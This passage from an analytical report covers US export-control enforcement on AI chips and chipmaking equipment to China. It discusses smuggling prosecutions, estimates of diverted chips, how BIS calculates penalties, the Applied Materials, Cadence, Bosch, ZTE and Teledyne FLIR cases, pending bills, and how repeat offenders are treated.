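The total matches the official count only if Hao Global, a company, counts as a defendant and the Texas charges count as one investigation. The second assumption is debatable, because Gong and Yuan are accused of schemes partly separate from Hsu's, but the Justice Department announced all the charges together as one operation. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five cases, which fits the same list without Georgia. It also mentions that a court excluded key evidence but doesn't name the case, so at least one of these prosecutions may have weakened since the government announced it.

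The number of defendants is a poor measure of the number of firms involved. Sixteen of the 17 defendants are people, and many of the companies in the court papers, including the suppliers, face no charges.

### Purchases that may have been lawful

Chinese companies have gained access to some advanced chips without smuggling. A company can buy chips through a subsidiary in another country and use them there, or rent chips that a foreign company owns. Neither arrangement requires a false label or a fake customer, and at least some of these transactions may have been legal.

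The dispute over subsidiaries concerns the period before 31 May 2026, when BIS issued its guidance on the headquarters test. BIS says the guidance changed nothing, because the test had applied since November 2023. But Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg reporting, describes an argument within the Trump administration over whether its policy had left a gap. Some officials worried that suppliers had used such a gap to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200, to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore without a licence.

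The doubt arose because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved some existing licence requirements to a different part of the regulations. After the administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, distributors began to ask whether those older requirements were suspended too. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" reached Washington officials on 29 May 2026 and argued that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions. BIS published its guidance two days later, on a Sunday.

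Tech Times puts the possible gap at nearly 18 months, which is an overestimate. The guidance came about twelve and a half months after the May 2025 announcement. Even counting from the rule's publication in January 2025, the gap is less than 17 months.

BIS has the better legal argument, because the administration's announcement concerned enforcement and did not repeal the 2023 requirement. Suppliers can still reasonably complain about the lack of clarity. This matters most in a criminal case, where prosecutors must show that the defendant broke the law wilfully. That would be much harder to show for a supplier that took legal advice and openly sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary in early 2026 than for someone who invented a Thai customer.

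In November 2026, CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The export rules generally don't cover the first purchase, even if the buyer's parent company is in Beijing, because the chips don't leave the country. Whether the companies needed a licence to send them abroad later depends on the date and the recipient. Before the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian-owned company could normally receive the chips for its own use without a licence, but a company with the same Chinese parent as the US buyer could not.

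CBS's findings therefore don't establish that these companies broke the law, but they show a weakness in the headquarters test. A Chinese-owned firm can acquire the chips in the United States without triggering the test, and BIS may not learn of a problem until the firm exports them. Yuan's employer in the Texas case was also a Chinese-owned company in the United States, but the charge against him concerns concealing exports, and buying chips alone would not have led to it.

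### How many chips were diverted?

Nobody has a direct count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The best-known estimate is from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. They inferred the total from incomplete evidence, including press reports of individual deals. The weakest part of any such method is the assumption about how much smuggling goes unreported. The total is double what journalists report if they hear of half the large deals, but ten times as much if they hear of only a tenth. The estimate predates the licensed sales of 2026, so it is now mainly of historical use.

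The criminal cases allow a rough check. Lui's 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. An H100 server normally holds eight chips, which works out at about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server. At that price:

- The $300 million of servers in the Earthmade case would contain about 8,500 chips.
- The $50 million of goods that Hsu got to China would amount to about 1,400.
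- The Florida defendants allegedly delivered 400, and the Georgia defendants none.
- ALX Solutions' "tens of millions of dollars" could mean anything from several hundred to nearly 3,000.

Together, these come to roughly 11,000 to 13,000 chips. The $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would buy about 71,000 chips at the same price, but the true number is probably lower because some of the servers contained newer, more expensive chips. All six investigations together would cover at most about 84,000 chips over several years, compared with the think tank's median estimate of 140,000 for 2024 alone.

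The weakest assumption is that one price applies to different products and years. The calculation also depends on the prosecutors' figures being true, and it omits schemes that investigators have not found or charged. It can't confirm the median, but it suggests that the bottom of the range is too low. If even a fifth of the alleged Supermicro diversion took place in 2024, that case alone would account for more than 10,000 chips that year, unless the newer servers cost far more than Lui's.

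Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo, quoted by Maruccia, said that smuggling chips for data centres is "extremely difficult and risky" because the centres are so large and complex, and that Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products. He also said that the company's export controls are rigorous and cover second-hand sales of older chips.

The point about repairs has some merit, since a data centre that can't get replacement parts or technical help will lose capacity over time. But it is better evidence that smuggled chips cost more to use than that few of them reach China. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to prefer low estimates, because evidence of widespread smuggling strengthens the case for tighter controls on its sales. The alleged quantities are substantial. The Earthmade case involves about 8,500 chips, which would be more than eleven times the 750 H100s at which BIS's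 new rule on remote access begins to apply. Prosecutors have not shown that those chips ended up in one place, so the chips may have gone to many small buyers instead of a single large data centre.

Licensed H200 sales have since reduced the need for some of this smuggling, but Chinese buyers who want Blackwell chips on the mainland still have a reason to pay smugglers. Beijing's import limits may also sustain some demand for smuggled H200s.

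## What penalties can be imposed, and how is a fine worked out?

People charged with smuggling AI chips risk prison. An established company that ships goods without a licence is more likely to face a civil penalty from BIS, which doesn't have to show that anyone meant to break the law.

Under ECRA, BIS can fine a violator up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018. It rises with inflation and has been $374,474 since January 2025. BIS can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting.

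The two limits are equal at a transaction value of $187,237. Below that, the fixed sum sets the maximum, and above it, the transaction value does. An H100 server in the Earthmade case cost about $281,000, so the transaction value would set the maximum even for a shipment of one server.

In a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove wilfulness, a court can impose up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It can also order forfeiture of the proceeds of the crime or property used in it. Actual sentences are usually far shorter than the maximum. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the 65 convictions from its investigations in fiscal 2025 led to 2,668 months of imprisonment, an average of about 41 months. That average covers every kind of export crime and includes convicted companies, which can't go to prison. The defendant in what appears to be the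 ALX Solutions case was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

### How BIS sets the base penalty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also explains how it calculates settlements in its guidelines on responding to violations. It starts with the value of the transaction, which it takes from invoices, shipping documents and customs declarations. If these don't establish the value, BIS can use the market value of the goods or the company's gain from the deal. For leased equipment, it generally uses the value of the lease. If a company unlawfully leased out a $281,000 server for $50,000, the transaction value would therefore normally be $50,000, and the maximum penalty would be the fixed sum.

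The director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement then decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. The director looks mainly at whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how far the violation harmed national security or foreign policy.

The other question is whether the company reported itself. For a significant violation, it should notify BIS as soon as possible after discovering the problem, and it normally has 180 days from then to submit a full account. The answers to the two questions determine the base penalty:

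| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company reported itself | Up to half the transaction value | Up to half the statutory maximum |
| Company did not report itself | Up to the transaction value | Up to the statutory maximum |

Suppose a company unlawfully exports $10 million of AI servers in one shipment. The statutory maximum is $20 million. If the case is not egregious, the base penalty is at most $5 million if the company discloses the violation itself and $10 million if it does not. If the case is egregious, those limits rise to $10 million with self-disclosure and $20 million without it. A company that reports an egregious violation has the same maximum base penalty as one that fails to report a non-egregious violation.

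These limits date from September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) removed much lower caps for non-egregious cases. Those caps were $125,000 per violation if the company had reported itself and $250,000 if it had not. Under them, a company that disclosed an unlawful $100 million transaction faced a base penalty of at most $125,000, compared with up to $50 million now.

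### What raises or lowers the amount

BIS adjusts the base penalty for the circumstances of the case, but can't go above the statutory maximum. Concealment, earlier warnings and the involvement of senior managers all count against a company. BIS can now also increase the penalty if a company deliberately chose not to report a significant violation. Before 2024, such a company only lost the discount for disclosure.

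BIS also considers the company's size, experience and past record, and whether it had a working compliance programme. The American software firm Lambda Research agreed in October 2026 to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations, some of which involved sales and automatic updates to a Huawei subsidiary in Japan. According to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026), the company's lack of written export procedures and trained staff counted against it. Even so, the penalty was about 8% of the $24.7 million that results from applying only the fixed sum to each of the 66 violations.

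A company can lower its penalty by stopping the conduct, fixing the cause and cooperating unusually well. It can also argue that BIS would probably have granted it a licence if it had applied for one. A firm that sent H200 chips to China in 2024 could hardly use this argument, because BIS applied a presumption of denial to such licence applications at the time. The argument would be more plausible for a shipment after January 2026, if the customer and the chips could have met the conditions of the new licensing route.

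The guidelines give no percentages for any of these factors. Earlier versions did, such as a reduction of up to 25% for a first violation, but BIS removed them because companies had begun to treat them as entitlements. Removing them makes sense for a first violation that was deliberate, but it also makes the final amount hard to predict, since two companies in the same box of the table can pay very different sums.

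One shipment can break several rules. An exporter who misclassifies a product may ship it without a licence and make two false statements in the export filing, committing three violations. BIS generally doesn't charge all of them. If a case settles before BIS issues a formal charging letter, the agency usually counts only the most serious violation in each transaction.

### Applied Materials and the route through South Korea

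In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary $252,500,300 in a case over ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon wafers to change how they conduct electricity. The buyer was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. Applied Materials admitted the conduct when it settled (BIS, *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, 2026).

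Until September 2020, Applied Materials built the main parts of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC, for which it did not need a licence. That spring, its trade staff had begun to prepare for possible restrictions on SMIC and other customers. They planned a "dual-build" process, in which the Gloucester plant would build part of each machine and send it to South Korea with the remaining components. The subsidiary there would finish and test the machine, then ship it to China.

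On 25 September 2020, BIS sent Applied Materials an is-informed letter requiring a licence for this equipment. The next day a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

Applied Materials did apply for licences to keep shipping from Massachusetts. While it waited, SMIC's other potential suppliers were offering to deliver immediately. Applied Materials stood to lose between $112 million and $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. It went ahead with the South Korean route in March 2021. BIS counted 54 unlicensed re-exports by June 2022, and two attempted ones.

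The company's legal argument relied on "substantial transformation". Its trade staff believed that the work in South Korea changed the machines enough to make them foreign products, and that neither the de minimis limit nor a foreign direct product rule then brought them under the EAR. They drew up a checklist and paid particular attention to the hours of labour in South Korea. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode the block when a machine met the checklist's criteria.

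BIS rejected the first step of the argument. Substantial transformation is a customs law concept that does not appear in the EAR. BIS considered where production had started and where the parts had come from. Gloucester had begun building each machine to fill an order from SMIC, and it had supplied virtually all the remaining parts, including those of foreign origin. One type of module was only stored in South Korea. In BIS's view, the South Korean workers were completing an American machine, so it remained a US-origin product. Because there was no foreign-made product, the permitted share of US content was irrelevant.

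BIS's argument is convincing on these facts, because Applied Materials used the process only for SMIC and continued to ship implanters to its other customers from Gloucester. But the case settled, so no judge tested the reasoning, and BIS based its conclusion partly on how few parts had come from outside the United States. Mondaq (2026) points out that manufacturers still have to decide whether products begun in the United States and finished abroad are sufficiently foreign. A maker of AI servers would gain little from showing that its servers are, because an advanced chip remains subject to the EAR inside a foreign-made server.

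The size of the penalty follows from the value test:

- Fixed sum: 56 violations × $374,474 = $20,970,544
- Value: 2 × $126,250,150 = $252,500,300

BIS applies the test to each violation separately, but the average transaction was worth about $2.25 million, twelve times the level above which the maximum fine is based on the transaction's value instead of the fixed sum. If Congress had set only the fixed sum, the maximum total fine would have been about $21 million, less than a fifth of one year's implanter sales to SMIC.

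Mondaq notes that BIS settles most cases for less than the maximum, and often much less. Applied Materials paid the maximum even though BIS described the cause as a misunderstanding. A good-faith misreading of the rules can end with a warning letter, but Applied Materials had received a direct notice about SMIC, its senior leadership backed the plan, and it was experienced, having applied for more than 1,100 licences. The penalty is also the top of the range for egregious violations that a company did not report, which is probably how BIS classified the case.

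The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, closed their own reviews without taking action, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026). That outcome is consistent with a misunderstanding, although prosecutors can drop a case for other reasons.

Along with the penalty, BIS required Applied Materials to carry out two internal audits of its exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The first covers 2026 and is due by July 2027, and the second covers 2027 and is due a year later. BIS also issued a three-year denial order but suspended it. If active, the order would stop the company's own exports and prevent other companies from supplying it with American goods for export. This would threaten the whole business, because about 90% of Applied Materials' revenue came from abroad during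 the period of the violations.

BIS can activate the suspended denial order if the company pays late or fails to deliver an audit on time. The suspension clause does not list a new export violation as a ground for activating the order, so BIS would have to address one in a new case. The audits are also a weaker check than an outside review because the company's own staff can conduct them.

### Exyte, Bosch and Cadence

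Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, also broke the rules by supplying SMIC. Its Chinese subsidiary arranged for local distributors to deliver 884 flowmeters, pressure transmitters and other instruments to SMIC's Beijing plant in 2021 and 2022. The goods were already in China and most were fairly ordinary, but the Entity List also covers transfers within a country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, the subsidiary knew who the customer was but didn't realise that it needed a licence. Exyte investigated, reported the transfers and agreed to pay $1.5 million.

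Mondaq (2026) puts Exyte's maximum fine at $5.7 million, twice the $2.85 million total value of the goods. This is too low, because the law caps the fine for each violation at $374,474 or twice the value of the goods, whichever is greater. Ten of the 13 violations involved less than $187,237 of goods, so each carried a maximum of $374,474, even one that involved two flowmeters worth $993. The 13 maximums total about $8.4 million. Exyte paid about 18% of that, compared with 26% of Mondaq's figure.

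Bosch, which also reported itself, is a clearer example of how the guidelines work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) concerns 109 violations involving goods worth $72,369,361. The penalty was $36,184,680, half the value of the goods, which is the maximum for a disclosed case that is not egregious. BIS suspended about $3.6 million of it to account for profits that Bosch agreed to surrender to the Justice Department. Under the caps that applied before September 2024, the base penalty for the same violations could not have exceeded $13.6 million.

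Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip design tools, received much harsher treatment. It admitted selling $45.3 million of hardware, software and technology to China's National University of Defense Technology, which develops supercomputers for military use and was on the Entity List. The sales went through a customer account in the name of "Central South CAD Center". Cadence had reason to know who the real customer was, because some of the equipment was installed on the university's campus. It eventually froze the account but then agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, a company with links to the university.

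In July 2025, Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million. It also pleaded guilty in a criminal case, and the two settlements totaled $140 million, according to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025). The BIS settlement was based partly on Cadence's awareness of a "high probability" that it was supplying the university.

| Company | Goods | Value | Self-disclosure | BIS penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
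|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment | $126.3 million | None announced | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Cadence | Chip design tools | $45.3 million | None announced | $95 million | 210% |
| Bosch | Sensors and automotive software | $72.4 million | Yes | $36.2 million | 50% |
| Exyte | Factory instruments | $2.9 million | Yes | $1.5 million | 53% |

Cadence could pay more than twice the $45.3 million because its settlement also covered two later violations, and because the fixed sum would have applied to any small transactions.

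Exyte and Bosch, which reported themselves, paid about a quarter as much, relative to the value of their goods, as the two companies that apparently didn't. Disclosure can't explain the whole difference, because under the guidelines it only halves the ceiling on the fine. The ceiling is halved again if the violation isn't found to be egregious. Exyte and Bosch may also have been more willing to come forward because their conduct was less serious.

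### Has any company paid a civil penalty over AI chips?

As of 5 December 2026, no company appears to have paid the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a civil penalty over AI chips or servers. The major cases concern chipmaking equipment, design tools and other goods. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) announces the penalties against Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch but none for AI chips. The page leaves out some smaller settlements, including those with Exyte and Lambda, so it could also be missing a minor AI chip case, though a large one would be hard to miss.

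The absence is partly due to how long BIS takes to close a case. The government has also chosen to prosecute the alleged smugglers, and a civil penalty may do little against them. If BIS proved the allegations about Earthmade Computer's $300 million of servers in a civil case, the maximum penalty would be at least $600 million, which a small dealer could probably never pay. BIS can suspend or defer a penalty if the company has limited means. The value test is a greater threat to a large manufacturer or distributor with money and a business to protect.

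### The "18-fold" increase in penalties

BIS reports that penalties rose 18-fold, from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. The rounded figures in fact give a ratio of about 20. They combine BIS's civil penalties with the fines, forfeitures and restitution that courts ordered in criminal cases:

| Calendar year | Civil penalties | Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | Total |
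|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | $10 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| 2025 | $108 million | $216 million | $324 million |

Cadence accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Without it, the civil total would have risen only from about $10 million to $13 million.

The comparison also starts from a low base. In 2023, BIS imposed its largest stand-alone penalty, $300 million, on the hard-drive maker Seagate, according to Supply Chain Dive's coverage of Applied Materials. That was almost three times the civil total for 2025, so comparing 2025 with 2023 would show a sharp fall in civil penalties and would be just as misleading about how hard BIS was working.

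Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that civil penalties had already doubled from the previous year. The settlements with Applied Materials, Bosch, Exyte and Lambda total about $292 million, but Applied Materials alone accounts for 86% of that.

The rise in criminal penalties is harder to attribute to one company. Cadence's plea agreement included $45 million in forfeitures, but even if all of that was counted in 2025, $171 million would remain from other cases. Indictments also rose 45%, from 112 to 162. The number of indictments is probably a better guide to the change in enforcement activity than the money, although it isn't limited to AI chips.

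Peters has also argued that BIS's enforcement brings in far more than it costs. He told Congress that in fiscal 2025 it produced about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution on a budget of $87 million. This claim holds up better than the 18-fold one, because subtracting the $140 million from Cadence still leaves about $138 million, which is more than the budget.

### Bills to raise the maximums

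Peters told Congress in February 2026 that ECRA's penalties are too low, comparing its fixed sum of about $374,000 per violation with the $1.2 million available under the law on arms exports. The difference matters for cheap goods such as Exyte's flowmeters, but much less for expensive equipment. At $1.2 million each, Applied Materials' 56 violations would come to about $67 million, far less than the company paid under the value test.

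A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 5853, would raise the fixed limit from the original $300,000 to $1.2 million, and the other limit from twice to four times the value of the transaction (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025). The maximum for a case like Applied Materials' would be $505 million. For one like Exyte's, it would rise from $8.4 million to about $21.8 million, mostly because of the higher fixed limit.

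The bill would have less effect on companies whose violations are not egregious, because BIS bases their penalties on the transaction value rather than the statutory maximum. The ceiling on Bosch's base penalty, for example, would still have been $36.2 million. BIS would have to revise its guidelines to change that.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 5853 by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim introduced a matching bill in June. BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026) still listed it as in committee in August. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

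The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8202, which would give the government ten years to bring an export control case, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The current limit is five years. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports that BIS supports the extension.

This change could matter more for AI chips than higher fines. Investigations that take four or five years leave BIS little time to spare, especially if it discovers a shipment late. Currently, BIS can ask a company to sign an agreement that suspends the time limit, and it may reduce the penalty in return. Cadence settled in 2025 over sales that began in 2015. A company that expects the time limit to protect it has good reason to refuse, and under the guidelines BIS can't count the refusal against it.

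## How does the law treat a firm that breaks the rules again?

ECRA sets the same maximum penalty for a repeat violation as for a first one. A company's past violations still matter because BIS and prosecutors have wide discretion below that maximum.

People call a firm a repeat offender in four different situations:

- It commits a new violation after a penalty or conviction.
- It carries on after BIS has sent it a warning letter.
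- It makes many unlawful shipments within one scheme.
- Its owners or managers have broken the rules before, under another company's name.

### A new violation after a penalty or conviction

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidelines for settling cases, a company's "regulatory history" consists of its earlier penalties, settlements and warning letters. BIS also considers past criminal convictions and agreements with prosecutors.

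Until September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered a firm's earlier cases only if they fell within the five years before the new transaction. It has since dropped that limit, so an earlier order can count however old it is. BIS explained that it wanted to focus on the most relevant earlier conduct, but that aim does not obviously call for including older cases. A better reason would be that a serious case can stay relevant for more than five years, especially if the same managers are still in charge. BIS did not say how much less weight an old case should get than a recent one.

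First offenders no longer get a fixed reduction, but a company can still argue that its good record should count in its favour.

BIS can increase the base penalty for a firm with a bad record. It can also count that record towards finding a case egregious, although it gives more weight to wilfulness, awareness and harm. A deliberate first violation can therefore bring a larger penalty than a careless second one.

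### Conduct that continues after a warning letter

A warning letter adds to a company's regulatory history. It can also establish "prior notice", meaning that the company knew or should have known that its conduct, or similar conduct, was a violation. BIS considers prior notice when deciding whether a violation was wilful or reckless, so the letter may hurt the company more as evidence of what it knew than as part of its record.

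Whether an earlier warning letter helps show that a company knowingly broke the rules depends on what the letter was about. A company that misclassifies its servers after being warned about the same mistake will struggle to argue that the second one was innocent. A letter about missing paperwork would be little evidence of whether the company knowingly sold chips to a listed buyer. Notice can also come from other documents, such as the is-informed letter that Applied Materials received about SMIC.

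Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, criminal charges may be particularly appropriate against a company that had already been warned or sanctioned and did not do enough to prevent further misconduct.

### Many shipments within one scheme

A company that makes fifty unlawful shipments before anyone catches it has committed multiple violations, but it has not reoffended after a penalty. BIS considers whether the shipments were isolated or formed a "pattern of conduct". Each shipment can count as a separate violation, so the maximum fine grows with the number of shipments.

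One innocent misclassification can make every later sale of a product a violation, so a large number of violations does not necessarily mean serious wrongdoing. BIS takes this into account when it decides whether to bring charges and whether a case is egregious. Bosch's 109 violations, for example, led to the maximum penalty for a non-egregious case.

BIS is more likely to seek a larger fine or a denial order when a company has committed several unrelated violations, because they suggest that its controls are weak in general. Repeated unlicensed exports can justify a denial order even if a single one would have led only to a fine.

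### The same people under a new company name

BIS can count the past violations of a new company's owners, directors, officers or other related people against the company when effective enforcement requires it. BIS can also extend a denial order to people and companies connected with the party the order names, to stop them from trading in that party's place.

Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a company that reorganises as a new legal entity keeps its predecessor's history of misconduct, according to the commentary in Justia's *Determining the Fine*. A company that buys only another firm's physical assets, and not its ongoing business, does not take on that firm's history.

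These rules help only if investigators discover the connection. In June 2024, BIS began putting some addresses on the Entity List without a company name, so the licence requirement applies to every company using them. The first eight were in Hong Kong, and BIS linked them to shipments of sensitive goods to Russia. This is quicker than listing shell companies one by one, but a smuggler can get around it by renting another office.

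### Violations inherited through an acquisition

If a company buys a business and takes reasonable steps to find, correct and disclose that business's past violations, BIS typically ignores those violations when it settles other violations by the buyer. Prosecutors give the acquired firm's misconduct minimal weight if the buyer has fixed what caused it and brought the firm into a sound compliance programme. They give it no weight if the buyer found the misconduct while investigating the acquisition, reported it, cooperated and corrected it.

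Without such concessions, careful companies might avoid buying careless ones, which might then never improve. The concession protects only the buyer's own record, and BIS can still penalize the inherited violations.

### How prosecutors weigh an earlier case

The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to consider how old and how serious the earlier case was, whether it was similar to the new one, and whether the same people were involved. They should also consider whether the company was on probation or under supervision when it committed the new offence. Criminal cases that ended more than ten years before the new conduct, and civil and regulatory cases that ended more than five years before it, still count but generally carry less weight.

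Many corporate cases end without a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company keeps its promises. In a non-prosecution agreement, they don't file charges. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objects that the two sides negotiate these deals behind closed doors and that companies admit wrongdoing but escape the full consequences. Justice Department policy discourages giving the same company several such agreements, and a senior official must approve another one in writing.

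In March 2026, the Department of Justice introduced a single policy for almost all corporate crime. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026) explain in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* that this policy replaced the 2024 policy of the National Security Division, which handles export cases. Under the new policy, prosecutors will not charge a company that reports its own crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances.

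An earlier criminal case can be one of those circumstances. Under the Criminal Division's 2025 policy, the case had to be both less than five years old and based on similar misconduct, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy with Broader Reach* (2026). Under the new policy, either is enough. An export conviction more than five years old can therefore count if the new misconduct is similar, which could matter for a company such as Supermicro, whose record dates from 2006.

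A BIS fine is not criminal, so it doesn't trigger this provision. A company that BIS had fined twice could still avoid prosecution by reporting its next violation, although prosecutors may consider the fines under their general principles. The company would have to report to the Justice Department as well as BIS. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that a disclosure made only to a regulatory agency generally doesn't qualify.

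A company with a recent conviction can still get fairly lenient terms if it reports its own violation. Prosecutors will offer it a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, unless the aggravating circumstances are particularly egregious or there are several of them. They will also take 50% to 75% off the low end of the fine range in the sentencing guidelines. Mondaq's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* reports that these terms extend to export cases. A repeat offender that reports itself may therefore get better terms than a first offender that does not.

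This leniency makes sense if the main difficulty is finding violations, as it often is with AI chips. But the company may not get much supervision afterwards. The agreement does not include an independent monitor, an outside expert who checks a company's compliance and reports to the government. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move away from monitors.

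### Suspended denial orders

BIS's main tool against a further violation is the suspended denial order, which it issues but does not apply as long as the company meets certain conditions. If the company breaks them, BIS can activate the order without proving a new case from the beginning.

For a manufacturer that depends on American parts, an active denial order is a more serious threat than a fine because it can stop the company's business. The company can estimate a fine in advance and weigh it against the profit from a sale. The threat of a denial order means much less to a small dealer who can close one company and start another.

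Whether a new export violation can activate an order against a firm depends on the order's conditions. Applied Materials' conditions do not cover new export violations, but the Chinese telecoms company ZTE had accepted broader ones in 2017. Orrick's *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* (2018) explains that BIS could activate ZTE's order if the company breached the settlement or committed any further violation of the EAR.

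### ZTE

ZTE, which makes network equipment and phones, relied heavily on American chips and software in 2017. It had supplied Iran in violation of the US embargo and taken elaborate steps to hide this. That March it agreed to plead guilty and settled with BIS and other agencies, which also accused it of unlawful shipments to North Korea. The combined penalty was $1.19 billion, of which the government suspended about $300 million. ZTE also accepted an independent monitor, compliance audits and a seven-year suspended denial order.

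ZTE had promised to discipline the staff responsible. In letters of 30 November 2016 and 20 July 2017, it told the government that it had taken or would take action against 39 employees. On 2 February 2018, BIS asked for a report on what ZTE had done. On 6 March, the company admitted that it had made false statements in the letters.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Denial Order* states that ZTE did not issue the promised letters of reprimand until about a month after BIS's request, and that all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonus. ZTE sent BIS the first of its two letters before the settlement, so BIS agreed to suspend the denial order without knowing that the letter was false.

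BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018. According to JD Supra, BIS found ZTE "incapable of being, or unwilling to be a reliable and trustworthy recipient" of American goods and technology. ZTE objected that it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and had provided over 132,000 pages of documents. In its statement, published by TelecomTV, the company said BIS's case concerned late reprimands and bonus cuts as well as false statements.

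The late reprimands alone would have been a weak reason to shut down a large company. The false statements were a much better reason, because BIS relies on companies to report honestly on their own compliance. ZTE deserves limited credit for its admission, which came only after BIS asked for evidence.

The order barred American and foreign suppliers from providing ZTE with goods subject to the EAR. Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018) reported within days that the order was broadly affecting customers and suppliers. In May, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

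In June 2018 BIS agreed to a new settlement with ZTE. ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the terms. It had to replace its board and senior management and accept a compliance team that BIS chose and that reported to BIS for ten years. BIS also imposed a new ten-year denial order, which it again suspended, and lifted the ban in July.

The case for this settlement is that it gave BIS more than the ban could have. A bankrupt ZTE would have paid no further penalty and needed no monitor, and its American suppliers would have lost a major customer. BIS instead collected a large sum, removed the managers, gained a direct view of the company's exports and kept the power to shut ZTE down again.

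In May, before the settlement, President Trump announced that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business, and complained that too many Chinese jobs had been lost. The two countries were negotiating over trade at the time, and senators of both parties argued that he was bargaining away a law enforcement decision. In June the Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final law.

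A $1 billion settlement was hardly lenient for false statements about staff discipline. The criticism of the president's role is more convincing. BIS showed that it was willing to activate a denial order against a very large company, but other companies also learned that an order could become part of trade negotiations. A large Chinese company could reasonably expect Beijing to intervene on its behalf, but a smaller firm could not.

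### Teledyne FLIR

In February 2026, the American thermal-camera maker Teledyne FLIR agreed to pay BIS $1 million. It admitted 19 violations, all of which it had reported itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026). Its predecessor, FLIR Systems, had settled another case with BIS less than five years earlier.

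The earlier case concerned a thermal sensor that FLIR wanted the government to regulate under the EAR rather than under the stricter rules for military goods. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Settlement Agreement* (2021), FLIR admitted making inaccurate or incomplete statements about the sensor in 2012 and 2013. It had claimed that built-in encryption would prevent the sensor from working outside FLIR's cameras, but it never successfully developed that feature. It had also presented the sensor as a product for smartphones while planning to use it in small military reconnaissance drones.

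FLIR reported the violation itself, paid $307,922 and agreed to two internal audits. BIS called the violation egregious in its announcement, *FLIR Systems Resolves Allegations of Misrepresentations made to BIS* (2021). Teledyne Technologies bought FLIR two weeks later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC* covers conduct from before and after the 2021 settlement:

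| Violations | Dates | What the company admitted |
|---:|---|---|
| 9 | 2017–2018 | Undervaluing American parts, so that cameras sent from Sweden to China seemed not to need a licence |
| 1 | 2018 | Designing a fee arrangement partly to evade the licence requirement for a drone camera |
| 1 | May 2020–July 2023 | Failing to keep records that a licence required |
| 8 | June–December 2024 | Shipping cameras to a Hong Kong address on the Entity List |

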